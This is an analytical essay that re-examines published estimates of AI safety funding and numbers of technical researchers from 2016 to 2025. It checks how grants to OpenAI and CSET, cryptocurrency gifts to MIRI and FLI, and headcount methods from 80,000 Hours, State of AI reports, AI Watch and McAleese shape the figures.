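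CSET is harder to classify. Much of its policy research on AI and other security questions has little to do with AGI, and so probably falls outside the field as McAleese defines it. Open Philanthropy used a wider definition in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which did not assume that AI had to become generally intelligent to have an extreme effect on society. It gave the example of a few narrow systems that automate key parts of nuclear command and control and accidentally start a war. CSET fits this definition quite well because it advises governments on AI and security.

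One could count a share of CSET, as Farquhar did with organisations that worked only partly on AI safety. Counting half would add $5.5 million a year from 2019. Without OpenAI, the spending-year figure for 2019 would then be about $8.1 million. The table gives $13.58 million with all of CSET and $2.58 million with none. One half is arbitrary, but I think it is closer to the truth than either extreme.

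These decisions also determine the measured growth in grants. By spending year, the 2021 total is 17 per cent higher than the 2017 total if all five grants are included, more than ten times as high if the OpenAI grant is excluded, and 76 per cent higher if the CSET grant is excluded as well. All three figures are calculated correctly from the same public records, so a growth rate based on grant databases means little unless the compilers explain how they treated these two grants.

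### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

The grants described so far went from a fund to the people doing the work, usually for a set number of years. In 2021, after cryptocurrency prices had risen steeply, a few holders instead gave very large sums at once to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). MIRI had received a smaller wave of such gifts in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices also rose.

In 2021, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it $4 million. Together, the gifts would have covered about ten years of spending at MIRI's 2017 rate of about $1.9 million a year. MIRI's budget had probably grown since then, but it was still unlikely to spend all the money in 2021.

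McAleese's "Other" category includes the anonymous gift to MIRI, which he rounds to $15 million, and $25 million for FLI. He left out a $665 million gift to FLI, also from Buterin.

Leaving out the $665 million gift was sensible. It was worth about twice as much as all the AI safety grants that McAleese found from Open Philanthropy, and including it would make every other year in the chart look almost empty. But excluding it because of its size leaves the chart without a consistent rule, because the $25 million for the same institute is included.

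It is also unclear whether the $25 million was a separate gift or part of the $665 million that FLI had set aside for grants. If it was part of the $665 million, adding the two would count it twice.

The value of a gift like this is uncertain even on the day it is made, because the holder of a large amount of a thinly traded cryptocurrency may not be able to sell it all at the quoted price. One reader of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* started from a gift of $600 million, guessed that FLI could turn half of it into cash, and spread that over ten years to get $30 million a year. Another reader assumed that FLI would give away 10 per cent a year of more than $500 million, or at least $50 million a year.

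FLI seems to have made grants much more slowly. Someone commenting under the post had the impression that FLI did not know how to spend the money and would give far less than $30 million in 2024. McAleese estimated FLI's AI safety funding for that year from the grant programmes it had announced. His figure, which he marked as uncertain, was $5 million, less than 1% of the $665 million.

McAleese's $25 million figure for FLI in the chart is money that FLI received, while his $5 million figure for 2024 is money that FLI gave out. FLI passes much of its money on to researchers, so some of the same dollars could be counted twice, first as a gift to FLI and later as a grant from it. McAleese solved this problem for Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Leaving out gifts to FLI and counting only what it later grants or spends on its own projects would solve it here too.

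MIRI mostly does its own research, so the gifts to it would have to be spread over the years in which it spends them. If it spent the $19.6 million evenly over ten years, the gifts would add just under $2 million to spending in 2021. If gifts are instead counted when they arrived, those to MIRI and the $25 million for FLI total $44.6 million, more than three times what the five Open Philanthropy grants contributed to that year's spending.

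## Spending estimates for 2019 and 2020

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2020 that effective altruists were spending about $40 million a year on AI risk. That was 10 per cent of the $416 million a year that he thought the movement gave to all causes. He meant the figures to describe 2019. After a few adjustments, he published them in August 2021 in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*

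Todd wanted to see which causes got less of the movement's money than they should, not to measure the AI safety field. AI was one of ten rows in his table. He called the figures "extremely rough" and had not checked them with the people involved.

### How Todd reached $40 million

Todd built the $416 million from one large block of grant data and several guesses.

| Source of the money | $ million a year | Basis |
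|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about 260 | Average of its grants from 2017 to 2019, with minor adjustments |
| Other donors to charities that GiveWell recommends | 100 | $80 million from GiveWell's records, plus $20 million that GiveWell thought it had missed |
| Other donors to long-term causes and movement-building | 30 | Guess from the medium-sized donors Todd knew about, rounded up |
| Other donors to animal welfare | 23 | Scaled from the $30 million guess |
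| Other donors to global health, climate change and mental health | 6 | Guess |

These add up to $419 million, which is close enough to $416 million because the first figure is approximate. Only the Open Philanthropy money and the $30 million guess can include AI funding.

Todd divided the $30 million among causes according to his impressions and didn't give AI's share. In his table, AI accounts for a third of all the money going to long-term causes and movement-building. If AI also got a third of the $30 million, it would have received $10 million from that sum and another $30 million from Open Philanthropy. This split is only an illustration, and Todd described the $30 million he divided among causes as "especially uncertain".

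The $40 million covers only donations from people who gave explicitly as effective altruists, so it leaves out what companies spent on their own safety researchers. Farquhar had included that spending in his totals.

### How much depends on OpenAI and CSET

Todd averaged three years of Open Philanthropy's grants to smooth out its large multi-year awards. In a companion post for 80,000 Hours, he noted that the 2017 total was unusually high because of the OpenAI grant and another for malaria work. Open Philanthropy had also decided to keep its overall giving roughly constant for several years from 2017, so a three-year average was a reasonable guide to its usual spending.

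Averaging over three years gives the correct figure for the OpenAI grant, which was paid in instalments of $10 million a year. However, it overstates CSET's five-year grant of $55 million, giving $18.3 million a year instead of $11 million.

If Todd counted both grants in full under AI, they accounted for $28.3 million a year, or 71 per cent, of his $40 million, and everything else came to $11.7 million.

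Todd doesn't say where he put CSET or what his minor adjustments were. He can't have put all of it under "Other global catastrophic risk", because that row totals only $11 million a year. He most likely put it under AI, but that leaves very little room for other spending. Open Philanthropy's 2017 and 2019 grants to MIRI, its 2017 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute and its 2019 fellowships average about $3.6 million a year. With the OpenAI and CSET grants, Open Philanthropy's total comes to $31.9 million a year. Open Philanthropy made other AI grants too, so less than $8.1 million would be left for all other donors. Either Todd assigned a modest share of the $30 million to AI, or he counted only part of one of the large grants.

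The next table assumes that he included both in full. It compares his average with what the same grants would contribute if counted in the years the money was spent, in millions of dollars. The second-to-last row stays constant because there is no breakdown of it by year.

| Component | Todd's average | 2019, by spending year | 2020, by spending year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
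| CSET | 18.3 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Everything else | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Total | 40.0 | 32.7 | 22.7 |

By this accounting, Todd's figure for 2019 is about $7 million too high. The total fell by almost a third in 2020 because the OpenAI grant ended. The drop is weak evidence of a decline in safety research, since the grant probably paid for little of it.

Todd used his 10 per cent figure to argue that it was unfair to say AI dominated effective altruism. Excluding the two large grants strengthens his argument, since AI's share falls to 3 per cent. But the $40 million figure is less reliable as an estimate of spending on AI safety research, because more than two-thirds of it may have gone to OpenAI and CSET, which both did a lot of other work.

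### The 430 people working on AI

Todd also estimated that about 430 highly engaged members of the movement were working on AI. The 2019 EA Survey, a questionnaire for effective altruists, asked respondents to rate their engagement from 1 to 5 and to say which problems they were working on. Among those who chose 5, AI made up 18 per cent of the answers about problems. Todd applied that share to his figure of about 2,300 people at that level of engagement across the whole movement.

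The figure of 2,300 highly engaged members comes from Moss (2020). In *EA Survey 2019 Series*, Moss compared the survey with other records of the movement and estimated that around 40 per cent of highly engaged members had taken part. The survey included 926 of them, which implies a total of 2,315 (926 / 0.4). Moss posted this in June 2020, so Todd must have added the 430 after he made his original estimates early that year.

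The 430 is based on a share of survey answers, 18 per cent, and is not a count of researchers. Respondents could choose more than one problem, and Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose ten people all say they work on AI, and five of them also say they work on rationality. Ten of their 15 answers, or 67 per cent, are for AI. Applying that share to the ten people gives 6.7 working on AI, although all ten do at least some work on it. The 430 is not a number of full-time equivalents either, because someone who spends one day a week on AI can choose the same answer as someone who does nothing else.

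The survey question also didn't separate researchers from everyone else. A fundraiser or office manager at MIRI could reasonably say they worked on AI, and perhaps so could an engineer at a technology company whose job had nothing to do with safety. Level 5 describes involvement in effective altruism, such as leading a local group or working at an aligned organisation. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, students made up 29 to 36 per cent of respondents at each of levels 3 to 5. Some may have been doctoral students doing AI safety research, but others may have been undergraduates who only hoped to do it later.

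These problems mostly make 430 too high as a count of researchers, but Todd's method also misses researchers who had little to do with effective altruism. There is no way to tell from the survey how many such researchers there were.

### The October 2021 correction

In October 2021, Todd added a note to his post saying that he had misread the 2,300 figure as covering only people at level 5, when it covered levels 4 and 5. He didn't change the tables, so the column containing the 430 is still headed "Number of 5-engaged people".

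The survey had 456 respondents at level 5. If 40 per cent of people at that level took part, the movement had 1,140 of them, and 18 per cent of 1,140 is about 205. Todd's figure of 430 is therefore roughly twice as high as it should be as an estimate for level 5.

The figure of 430 works better as an estimate for levels 4 and 5 together, a group of about 2,300 people. Todd had looked at the level 4 answers and found them so similar that he didn't think it worth redoing the tables. Including them would have shifted the results slightly away from long-term causes, so 430 may be a little high even for the wider group. I would still keep the number, but label it as an estimate for levels 4 and 5.

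Both versions rest on thin evidence. Even if all 456 people at level 5 answered the question, 18 per cent of them is only 82 people. Todd's method multiplies this by more than five to reach 430, partly to allow for people who didn't take the survey and partly because of the mix-up over levels. The result also depends heavily on the 40 per cent response rate. At 30 per cent, the corrected estimate for levels 4 and 5 would be about 560, and at 50 per cent it would be about 330.

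The correction also affects Todd's conclusion about AI. He valued a year's work at $100,000, which made the work of 430 people worth $43 million, close to his $40 million estimate of funding. He therefore described AI as "balanced" between people and money. With the corrected count of 205 people, the work is worth $20.5 million, about half the funding. But he warned that the $100,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, so neither comparison is reliable.

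The adjusted figures still support one of Todd's conclusions, that AI was getting a much smaller share of the effective altruism movement's resources than leaders surveyed at a 2020 meeting wanted. Combining money and work, he estimated AI's share at 13 per cent. The leaders said it should be 28 per cent, though Todd acknowledged that the meeting had a high concentration of staff from organisations focused on the long-term future. Using 205 people at level 5, and correcting the other causes in the same way, lowers his estimate to about 11 per cent. Removing OpenAI and CSET from his original figures instead lowers it to about 9 per cent.

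### Two figures for 2020

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, put 2020 spending on AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million in his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. The book came out in March 2020, so the range can't be a total of actual spending for the year. It is better understood as his estimate of the annual rate of spending at the time.

Ord's range is so wide that it is hard to use as a check. It includes Todd's $40 million, the $22.7 million that his components give for 2020 when counted by spending year, and even half of the $40 million.

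Ord can't have taken the range from Todd's post, which appeared 17 months after the book, but the two estimates may still not be independent. Both men had helped to start effective altruism in Oxford, and Open Philanthropy's public grants were the obvious starting point for either estimate. It is unclear whether Ord used those grants, or whether he and Todd had discussed the numbers. If both estimates relied on the same grants, their agreement adds little evidence that either is accurate.

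80,000 Hours later gave a single figure for the same year, $50 million, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (August 2022). This is the top of Ord's range.

The profile's summary contrasts the $50 million with the billions that companies and others spent on making AI more capable. In the accompanying note, Hilton explains how he arrived at the billions but not the $50 million. He started from DeepMind's expenses of around £1 billion in 2020 and guessed that the company accounted for 10 per cent of spending on AI capabilities, which gives about £10 billion. He used $1 billion as a lower limit and wrote that even this would be "around 100 times" the amount spent on reducing risks from AI.

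But $1 billion is only 20 times $50 million. It would be 100 times the safety spending only if that spending were $10 million, the bottom of Ord's range. Hilton may have used the top of the range in one place and the bottom in the other, or the note may be left over from a draft with a lower figure. Both explanations are guesses. His main point doesn't depend on the explanation, because £10 billion was about $13 billion at the time, roughly 260 times even the $50 million figure.

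Hilton's figure of $50 million could also have come from Todd's work. Todd's organisation published the profile, and Hilton thanks him among those who reviewed or commented on it. In his companion post, Todd estimated that the movement's total giving had grown by 21 per cent a year since 2015. Applying that rate to his $40 million for 2019 gives $48 million for 2020, or about $50 million. Hilton may not have done this calculation, but the possibility is reason enough not to treat his figure as separate confirmation of Todd's.

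If Hilton did carry Todd's estimate forward, the average he used still included $10 million a year for OpenAI, even though that three-year grant had ended. Counted in the years the money was spent, Todd's components total only $22.7 million for 2020. To reach $50 million, donors would have had to fund another $27 million of work that year, more than twice everything in the $40 million apart from OpenAI and CSET. Less new giving would have been needed if Hilton's total included safety teams at companies, but he doesn't say whether it did.

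## Brief counts of technical researchers, 2017 to 2021

To show how small the AI safety field was, writers often quoted a single figure for its number of technical researchers. The best-known figures were about 30 in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* (2022), an EA Forum post by McAleese, lists all three and adds a new count. The figure of 50 is really from 2018, and the 2021 figure covers only seven organisations, so the three figures do not show that the field grew slowly for three years and then nearly doubled in one.

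### Todd's 30

The figure of 30 comes from a Twitter thread that Todd wrote in 2022 to dispute the idea that AI safety already had all the people it could use. According to McAleese's post, Todd replied that there were only about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 researchers in total, up from about 30 in 2017. More than 100,000 people, by comparison, were working on AI capabilities.

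McAleese's summary of the thread gives no method for the figure of 30. In a comment under the same post, Todd said the thread was "off the top of head" and missed the last year of growth. The 2017 figure is therefore one person's recollection five years later, although Todd was well placed to remember. At the time, 80,000 Hours said only that "fewer than 100 people in the world" were working on how to make AI safe.

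Farquhar's forecast for 2017 provides a rough check.

- He expected companies to spend $2.10 million on technical safety, enough for seven researchers at his $300,000 each.
- MIRI had seven research fellows.
- He expected universities to spend $1.48 million, which would pay for about 15 full-time researchers at a guessed $100,000 each.

The total is 29, very close to Todd's figure, but it depends heavily on the guess about university costs. At $50,000 per researcher the total would be 44, and at $150,000 it would be 24. Around 30 full-time equivalents is believable for 2017, though a headcount would have been higher.

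Todd's figures are much less useful for measuring growth, because figures he produced within about a year imply very different rates. A rise from 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2022 is growth of 27 per cent a year. If the 100 was a year out of date, as his comment suggests, growth was 35 per cent a year up to 2021. Before writing the comment, he had also published a newer estimate of 300 technical researchers in a footnote to an introduction to effective altruism, though he thought 300 was more likely to be too high than too low. Growth from 30 to 300 in five years would be 58 per cent a year.

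### The Vox figure is from 2018

McAleese dated the figure of 50 to 2020 and credited it to *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, an introduction to AI risk for general readers on the news site Vox. Vox published the article on 21 December 2018, and a copy that appeared on a blog within days already includes the number. The text also describes OpenAI as less than three years old, which would have been wrong by 2020.

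The later date may have arisen because people kept using the article as an introduction to the subject. The EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings on effective altruism, included a link to it on the EA Forum in November 2020. Someone who found it there could easily have thought the number was current.

Vox wrote that "it has been estimated" that around 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety, but didn't name the estimator or describe a method. The article repeats the number in an analogy where nearly all climate researchers work on managing today's droughts and wildfires, while "50 or so" work on a plan to turn things around. The writer disclosed donating to MIRI in 2017 and 2018, so the number may have come from someone in the field, though this is a guess. The estimate could also be older than the article.

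Moving the 50 back two years reverses the apparent pattern of growth.

| Step | If the 50 is from 2020 | If the 50 is from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| From 30 in 2017 to 50 | 19 per cent a year | 67 per cent in one year |
| From 50 to just under 100 in 2021 | About 100 per cent in one year | About 26 per cent a year |

The three counts don't reliably show when growth accelerated. Correcting the date moves most of the apparent acceleration from 2021 to 2018, but Todd's estimate of 30 for 2017 could easily be off by ten. If the true number was 40, the rise to 50 would be only 25 per cent. The 2021 figure also has a different scope from the other two.

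### Seven organisations in 2021

In October 2021, the technology investors Hogarth and Benaich (2021) wrote in their annual slide deck, *State of AI Report*, that fewer than 100 researchers worked on AI alignment at seven leading AI organisations. They credited the numbers to "primary research" by their own team but did not explain how the team decided whom to include. They counted only long-term alignment research, not safety work on nearer-term problems.

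Hogarth and Benaich charted the count for each of the seven organisations, distinguishing company labs from academic ones, and commented on three of them. They described DeepMind's alignment team, led by the company's co-founder and chief scientist, Shane Legg, as the largest and most established. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, had the highest share of its staff working on alignment, at 42 per cent, followed by "HCAI", presumably CHAI, at 36 per cent.

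CHAI's share of 36 per cent is surprisingly low for a centre whose whole purpose is to make AI safe. One likely reason is that its total staff included administrators, visitors and students working on other subjects. A commenter on McAleese's post noted that many people on CHAI's website didn't do AI safety research. CHAI reportedly had 24 staff at around that time, so the share amounts to about nine people. McAleese estimated that CHAI had 25 researchers in 2022. The centre may have grown in between, but most of the gap probably comes from the lower count's stricter test of who is an alignment researcher.

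If so, the 2021 count could be low even for the seven organisations it covers. It is best read as a count of people whose main job was long-term alignment, and a looser definition could have given a much larger number for the same organisations.

### Fewer than 50, or fewer than 100?

The executive summary of the same slide deck gives a different number, fewer than 50 researchers working full time on AI safety "at the major AI labs". This looks like a contradiction, especially since Hogarth and Benaich treat alignment as part of AI safety. Any set of organisations should have at least as many safety researchers as alignment researchers.

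The two figures are consistent if "major AI labs" means only the companies. In a hypothetical case where the companies had 45 alignment researchers and the academic groups had 35, there would be fewer than 50 at the major labs, as in the summary, and fewer than 100 at all seven organisations, as in the later slide. The colours in the chart confirm that the seven included academic groups. Part-time researchers could also account for some of the difference, because only the summary specifies full-time work.

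Neither figure was a total for the field. Hogarth and Benaich listed several smaller efforts on a separate slide, including Redwood Research, which had ten people, and the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had set up after leaving OpenAI. They also mentioned Ought, an organisation working on how to delegate open-ended thinking to AI systems, and David Krueger's new position at Cambridge. MIRI may also be missing, since it was a non-profit and the chart had colours only for industry and academic labs. Leaving it out would matter, because Farquhar had found more technical researchers at MIRI than anywhere else at the end of 2016.

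Adding these groups and independent researchers could easily bring the field's total above 100. But McAleese's summary of the slide gave the number of people working full time on technical alignment in 2021 as fewer than 100, without mentioning that the slide covered only seven organisations. A reader of his list would naturally take the figure as a worldwide total, like Vox's 50.

A simpler problem with using this figure to measure growth is that "fewer than 100" is only an upper limit. 80,000 Hours had used the same words in 2017, and the two statements are compatible with either no growth over the four years or growth from 30 people to 99.

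### Three hundred "at large AI labs"

A year later, the same investors, Benaich and Hogarth (2022), wrote in *State of AI Report 2022* that an estimated 300 safety researchers were working at large AI labs, "compared to under 100 in last year's report". This looked like very fast growth. They made it one of the report's four key takeaways and gave safety its own section for the first time.

They had credited the 2021 figure to their own team, but in their announcement of the 2022 edition they describe the 300 only as "estimated" and don't name a source. The source was most likely 80,000 Hours. In August 2022, two months before the new edition came out, Hilton's profile put the number of people working on AI risk at around 300, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,500. The profile took the figure from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field.

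Hilton's count was worldwide and included non-technical work. 80,000 Hours raised the estimate to 400 full-time equivalents in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), estimating that about three quarters did technical research and the rest did strategy and governance research or advocacy. If the same split applied to the original 300, about 225 were technical researchers, at companies, universities and non-profits or working independently.

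| | Hogarth and Benaich, 2021 | Benaich and Hogarth, 2022 | 80,000 Hours, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Fewer than 100 | 300 | Around 300 |
| Where people worked | Seven leading organisations | "Large AI labs" | Anywhere in the world |
| Work included | Long-term alignment research | Safety research | Direct work on existential risk from AI |

Two other estimates of 300 appeared at about the same time. Todd's footnote gave 300 technical researchers, and McAleese's new count came to 277, which he rounded to 300. Benaich and Hogarth may have used either of these instead. Both exclude governance researchers but still cover the whole field. None of the three possible sources supports the claim that 300 people worked at large labs.

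McAleese's figures for individual companies make the claim very hard to believe. He estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI each had 20 technical safety researchers and Anthropic had 15, for a total of 55. Even the upper ends of his ranges add up to only 150, half of what Benaich and Hogarth reported. His total is much closer to the "fewer than 50" in the 2021 executive summary, although he may have included people the State of AI team would have left out.

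A change in who is counted could produce the whole tripling. For example, a hypothetical field might have 90 alignment researchers at seven leading organisations, 135 technical researchers elsewhere, and 75 people in governance and advocacy. If one count covered only the seven organisations and a count the following year covered everyone, the total would rise from 90 to 300 even if nobody had joined or left.

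The field itself almost certainly did grow that year. McAleese listed six technical organisations founded in 2022, including the Center for AI Safety and Conjecture, with about ten researchers each. But the founding of these small groups is not evidence about hiring at the large labs.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an EA Forum post from March 2023, used the number more carefully. It repeated an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers in the whole field and called it plausible "if we're counting generously". At OpenAI, one of the largest labs, it counted about seven people on the scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 at the company.

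## Headcounts made since 2022 and projected backwards

The most detailed headcounts of the field date from 2022 and later, but McAleese used his to estimate the number of technical researchers in each earlier year. He did this in 2022 and again in 2025. His estimate for 2016 was about 25 researchers using the first method and about 108 using the second.

### AI Watch and the first 300

Hilton based his 2022 estimate of around 300 people on the AI Watch database. For each organisation, he estimated the proportion of listed staff working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He acknowledged in a note to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that this took a lot of subjective judgement. The total would be too low if the database was missing organisations, and too high if it counted people twice or still included people who had left.

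Issa Rice began building the website AI Watch in October 2017. Vipul Naik provided funding, and he and two others helped enter the data. Rice had no firm rule for including people, but he looked for original public work on AI safety, such as an academic paper or a few blog posts. He also included office managers at AI safety organisations. If a company was trying to build AGI and he couldn't tell which of its staff worked on safety, he added all of them.

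The resulting lists include far more people than any safety team. In June 2024, AI Watch had 363 people under OpenAI, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and 185 under MIRI, where McAleese had counted ten researchers two years earlier. It listed the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda under the Future of Life Institute. About two thirds of the 9,061 positions in the database had no end date, which could mean that the person was still there or that nobody had recorded when they left. Only 49 positions had the label "technical research".

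Much of the estimate therefore depended on Hilton's guesses about what share of the people at each organisation worked on safety. For the 2024 OpenAI list, assuming 5 per cent gives 18 people, and assuming 10 per cent gives 36.

The database also had gaps. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 post called it "very bad" because it lacked known researchers such as John Wentworth and Mark Xu. As far as the commenter could tell, it also left out Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Rice had written that the site covered the main organisations and mostly lacked individual researchers, so it may not have kept up with the new groups of 2021 and 2022. By June 2024 it included Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center.

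The missing groups matter less than the complaint suggests. McAleese's figures for Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and Apart Research add up to 16 technical researchers, which is a small addition to an estimate of 300 with an interval of 100 to 1,500. Independent researchers could have been a bigger omission, since McAleese found far more of them.

### From 300 to 400

80,000 Hours published the revised figure of 400 on its website in December 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton explained the change the next month in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023). The first estimate had taken three or four hours, and the second took about two days. He said the higher figure was meant to be a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers, so the increase of a third in a few months should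 not be read as growth in the field.

He decided that the new version would count full-time equivalents and exclude people who were still training for a career in AI safety. It would also leave out engineers who built AI systems that safety researchers might use but that weren't designed mainly for safety research. He then made three separate estimates.

| Starting point | Technical researchers | 90 per cent interval | Technical and governance |
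|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76 to 536 | 347 |
| A method by Gavin Leech that includes a share of academic computer science | 580 | 125 to 1,848 | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 count, with small changes | 267 | 110 to 552 | 348 |

Hilton combined the three estimates using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which is less sensitive to a single high estimate than an ordinary average is. This gave 312 technical researchers. Adding a governance figure calculated the same way brought the total to 419, which he rounded to 400.

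The total depends most on Leech's method. It falls to about 340 without that method, compared with about 480 without AI Watch and about 460 without McAleese's count. The choice of method therefore changes the total by more than the revision from 300 to 400 did.

The estimate of 400 is also weak support for McAleese's total of about 400, because his count was one of its three inputs. AI Watch is not a fully independent check either, since both lists came from people close to the AI safety community who wrote down the organisations they knew, and both could easily miss the same people.

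The revision also corrects the number of technical researchers among the original 300. Hilton had put their share at about two thirds, or 200 people, rather than the three quarters he used for the 400. The AI Watch estimate of technical researchers therefore barely changed, from about 200 to 196.

Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is almost useless as a count. He didn't think it was worth refining any of these numbers, since the field would be highly neglected whether it had 300 people or 400. That is reasonable for career advice, but it is a problem for measuring growth, because an error of 100 people can be larger than several years of hiring.

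### McAleese's 277 technical researchers

McAleese listed organisations in September 2022 and estimated how many full-time technical researchers each had. He used staff pages where he could, and otherwise asked people who worked there, counted the names on safety publications or used LinkedIn. He corrected the table several times after readers commented, and the final version totals 277 researchers.

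| Organisation | Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| MIRI | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Conjecture | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Fund for Alignment Research | 10 | 5 | 15 |
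| GoodAI | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| University groups of Sam Bowman, Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger | 23 | 9 | 30 |
| Seven groups with five researchers or fewer | 22 | 15 | 44 |
| Other | 80 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 277 | 99 | 558 |

The "Other" row makes up 29 per cent of the total. McAleese built it from people who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, and who didn't work at any of the listed organisations. An earlier version drew the complaint that it counted many people twice, because several of the forum's leading authors worked at MIRI, DeepMind or other groups in the table. He then checked the authors one by one.

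The new row avoids most of the double-counting, but it includes master's and doctoral students and participants in training programmes, at least some of whom Hilton's rules would have excluded. Posting on a forum is also poor evidence that someone works full time, and McAleese seems to have known this, since he gave a range of 15 to 150.

The range for the whole field, 99 to 558, comes from adding up all the low figures and all the high ones. McAleese labelled the individual ranges as 95 per cent intervals, but adding them up does not give a 95 per cent interval for the total. The true total would be as low as 99 only if he had overestimated almost every organisation by as much as he thought plausible. If the errors were unrelated, the usual rule for combining them would give a range of roughly 200 to 375. Some errors probably were related, because a stricter definition of a safety researcher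 would lower many of the estimates together. The right range therefore lies between these two.

McAleese himself was more cautious than his table. He concluded that the best order of magnitude was still around 100, "to be conservative".

### Drawing a straight line back to the founding year

McAleese had staff numbers only for 2022, so he estimated earlier years from the dates when organisations were founded. He assumed that each one began with no researchers and grew by the same number every year until 2022:

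researchers in year *t* = researchers in 2022 × (*t* − founding year) / (2022 − founding year)

He listed DeepMind as having 20 researchers in 2022 and a founding year of 2012. Four of the ten years between 2012 and 2022 had passed by 2016, so the formula gives 20 × 4/10 = 8 researchers for 2016. The table shows the results of the same calculation for every organisation he listed.

| Organisation | Founded | 2022 | 2016 | 2021 |
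|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 15 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| FHI | 2005 | 10 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| DeepMind | 2012 | 20 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| CHAI | 2016 | 30 | 0 | 25.0 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 20 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Steinhardt's group | 2016 | 8 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Krueger's group | 2016 | 7 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Alignment Forum authors | 2018 | 50 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Bowman's group | 2020 | 8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, Redwood Research, Alignment Research Center | 2021 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
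| Six groups | 2022 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 237 | 25.4 | 137.4 |

The 2022 total is 237 instead of 277 because McAleese didn't carry his later corrections into this table. The table still lists 15 people at MIRI, 30 at CHAI and 50 Alignment Forum authors, and it omits GoodAI and three small university groups. Correcting those figures and including the missing groups adds exactly 40.

His estimate of 28 per cent growth a year comes from a curve fitted to the totals for every year since 2000. It is too low for 2016 to 2021, when the totals rose from 25.4 to 137.4, or 40 per cent a year. The curve also fits the early totals badly. It gives about 200 researchers in 2022, which at 28 per cent a year implies 45 in 2016, compared with the actual total of 25.4.

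More than a quarter of the 2021 total comes from the Alignment Forum row. McAleese treated the forum's authors as if they were an organisation founded in 2018, so the row grows by 12.5 people a year from then on. But 2018 is the year the website opened, and people could work on alignment independently before then. Without this row, the total for 2021 is 100 and growth from 2016 is 32 per cent a year.

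### Checking the line against 2016

Farquhar's post for AI Impacts gives staff numbers from the time. It lists seven research fellows at MIRI at the end of 2016, compared with the straight-line estimate of 10.9, and 3 to 4 FTE at DeepMind, compared with an estimate of 8.

The MIRI error disappears with McAleese's corrected count of 10 researchers in 2022 instead of 15. The formula then gives 7.3 for 2016. This may be luck, since MIRI could have grown and then shrunk in between.

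The estimate for DeepMind is wrong for a different reason. McAleese's line starts at the company's founding, some years before it had a safety team. The line gives DeepMind four safety researchers in 2014, when Farquhar's spreadsheet shows no safety spending there. The team's starting date would have been a better choice, but it is harder to find.

McAleese's total of 25 for 2016 may be close to the truth anyway. The four largest technical groups Farquhar lists had 12 to 13 researchers between them, and his $1.22 million of university spending would pay for another 12 at a guessed $100,000 each. But nearly half of those roughly 25 people were at universities, while McAleese counts 25 at MIRI, FHI and DeepMind and none at CHAI, OpenAI or the other university groups. His errors roughly cancel in 2016, but there is no reason to expect the same in other years.

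The 2021 total leaves people out because the model starts every new organisation at zero. It includes nobody from Anthropic, Redwood Research or the Alignment Research Center, although Hogarth and Benaich reported that Redwood alone had ten people that year. McAleese later described the old model slightly differently, with each organisation starting at one person. That would give about 31 researchers in 2016 and 142 in 2021, so the difference is small.

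### The 2025 recount

McAleese repeated his count in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical research, and a curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 gave growth of 21 per cent a year. The analysis lists more organisations than the old post, but its estimates for each one are no firmer. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

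This time McAleese gave every organisation its 2025 staff count for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2025, so the model also uses 30 for 2016 and even for 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 commented under the post that the figure of about 50 for that year seemed too high, and that he would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and confirmed that the model works this way.

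Adding up the organisations by founding year gives these totals.

| Founded | Organisations | FTE added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2015 | MIRI 10, FHI 10, Google DeepMind 30, GoodAI 5, Roman Yampolskiy 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 2016 | Krueger's group 15, OpenAI 15, CHAI 10, Steinhardt's group 9, Truthful AI 3 | 52 | 108 |
| 2017 to 2020 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Sharon Li 10, four others 16 | 46 | 154 |
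| 2021 | Anthropic 40, the MATS training programme 20, Constellation 18, six others 32 | 110 | 264 |

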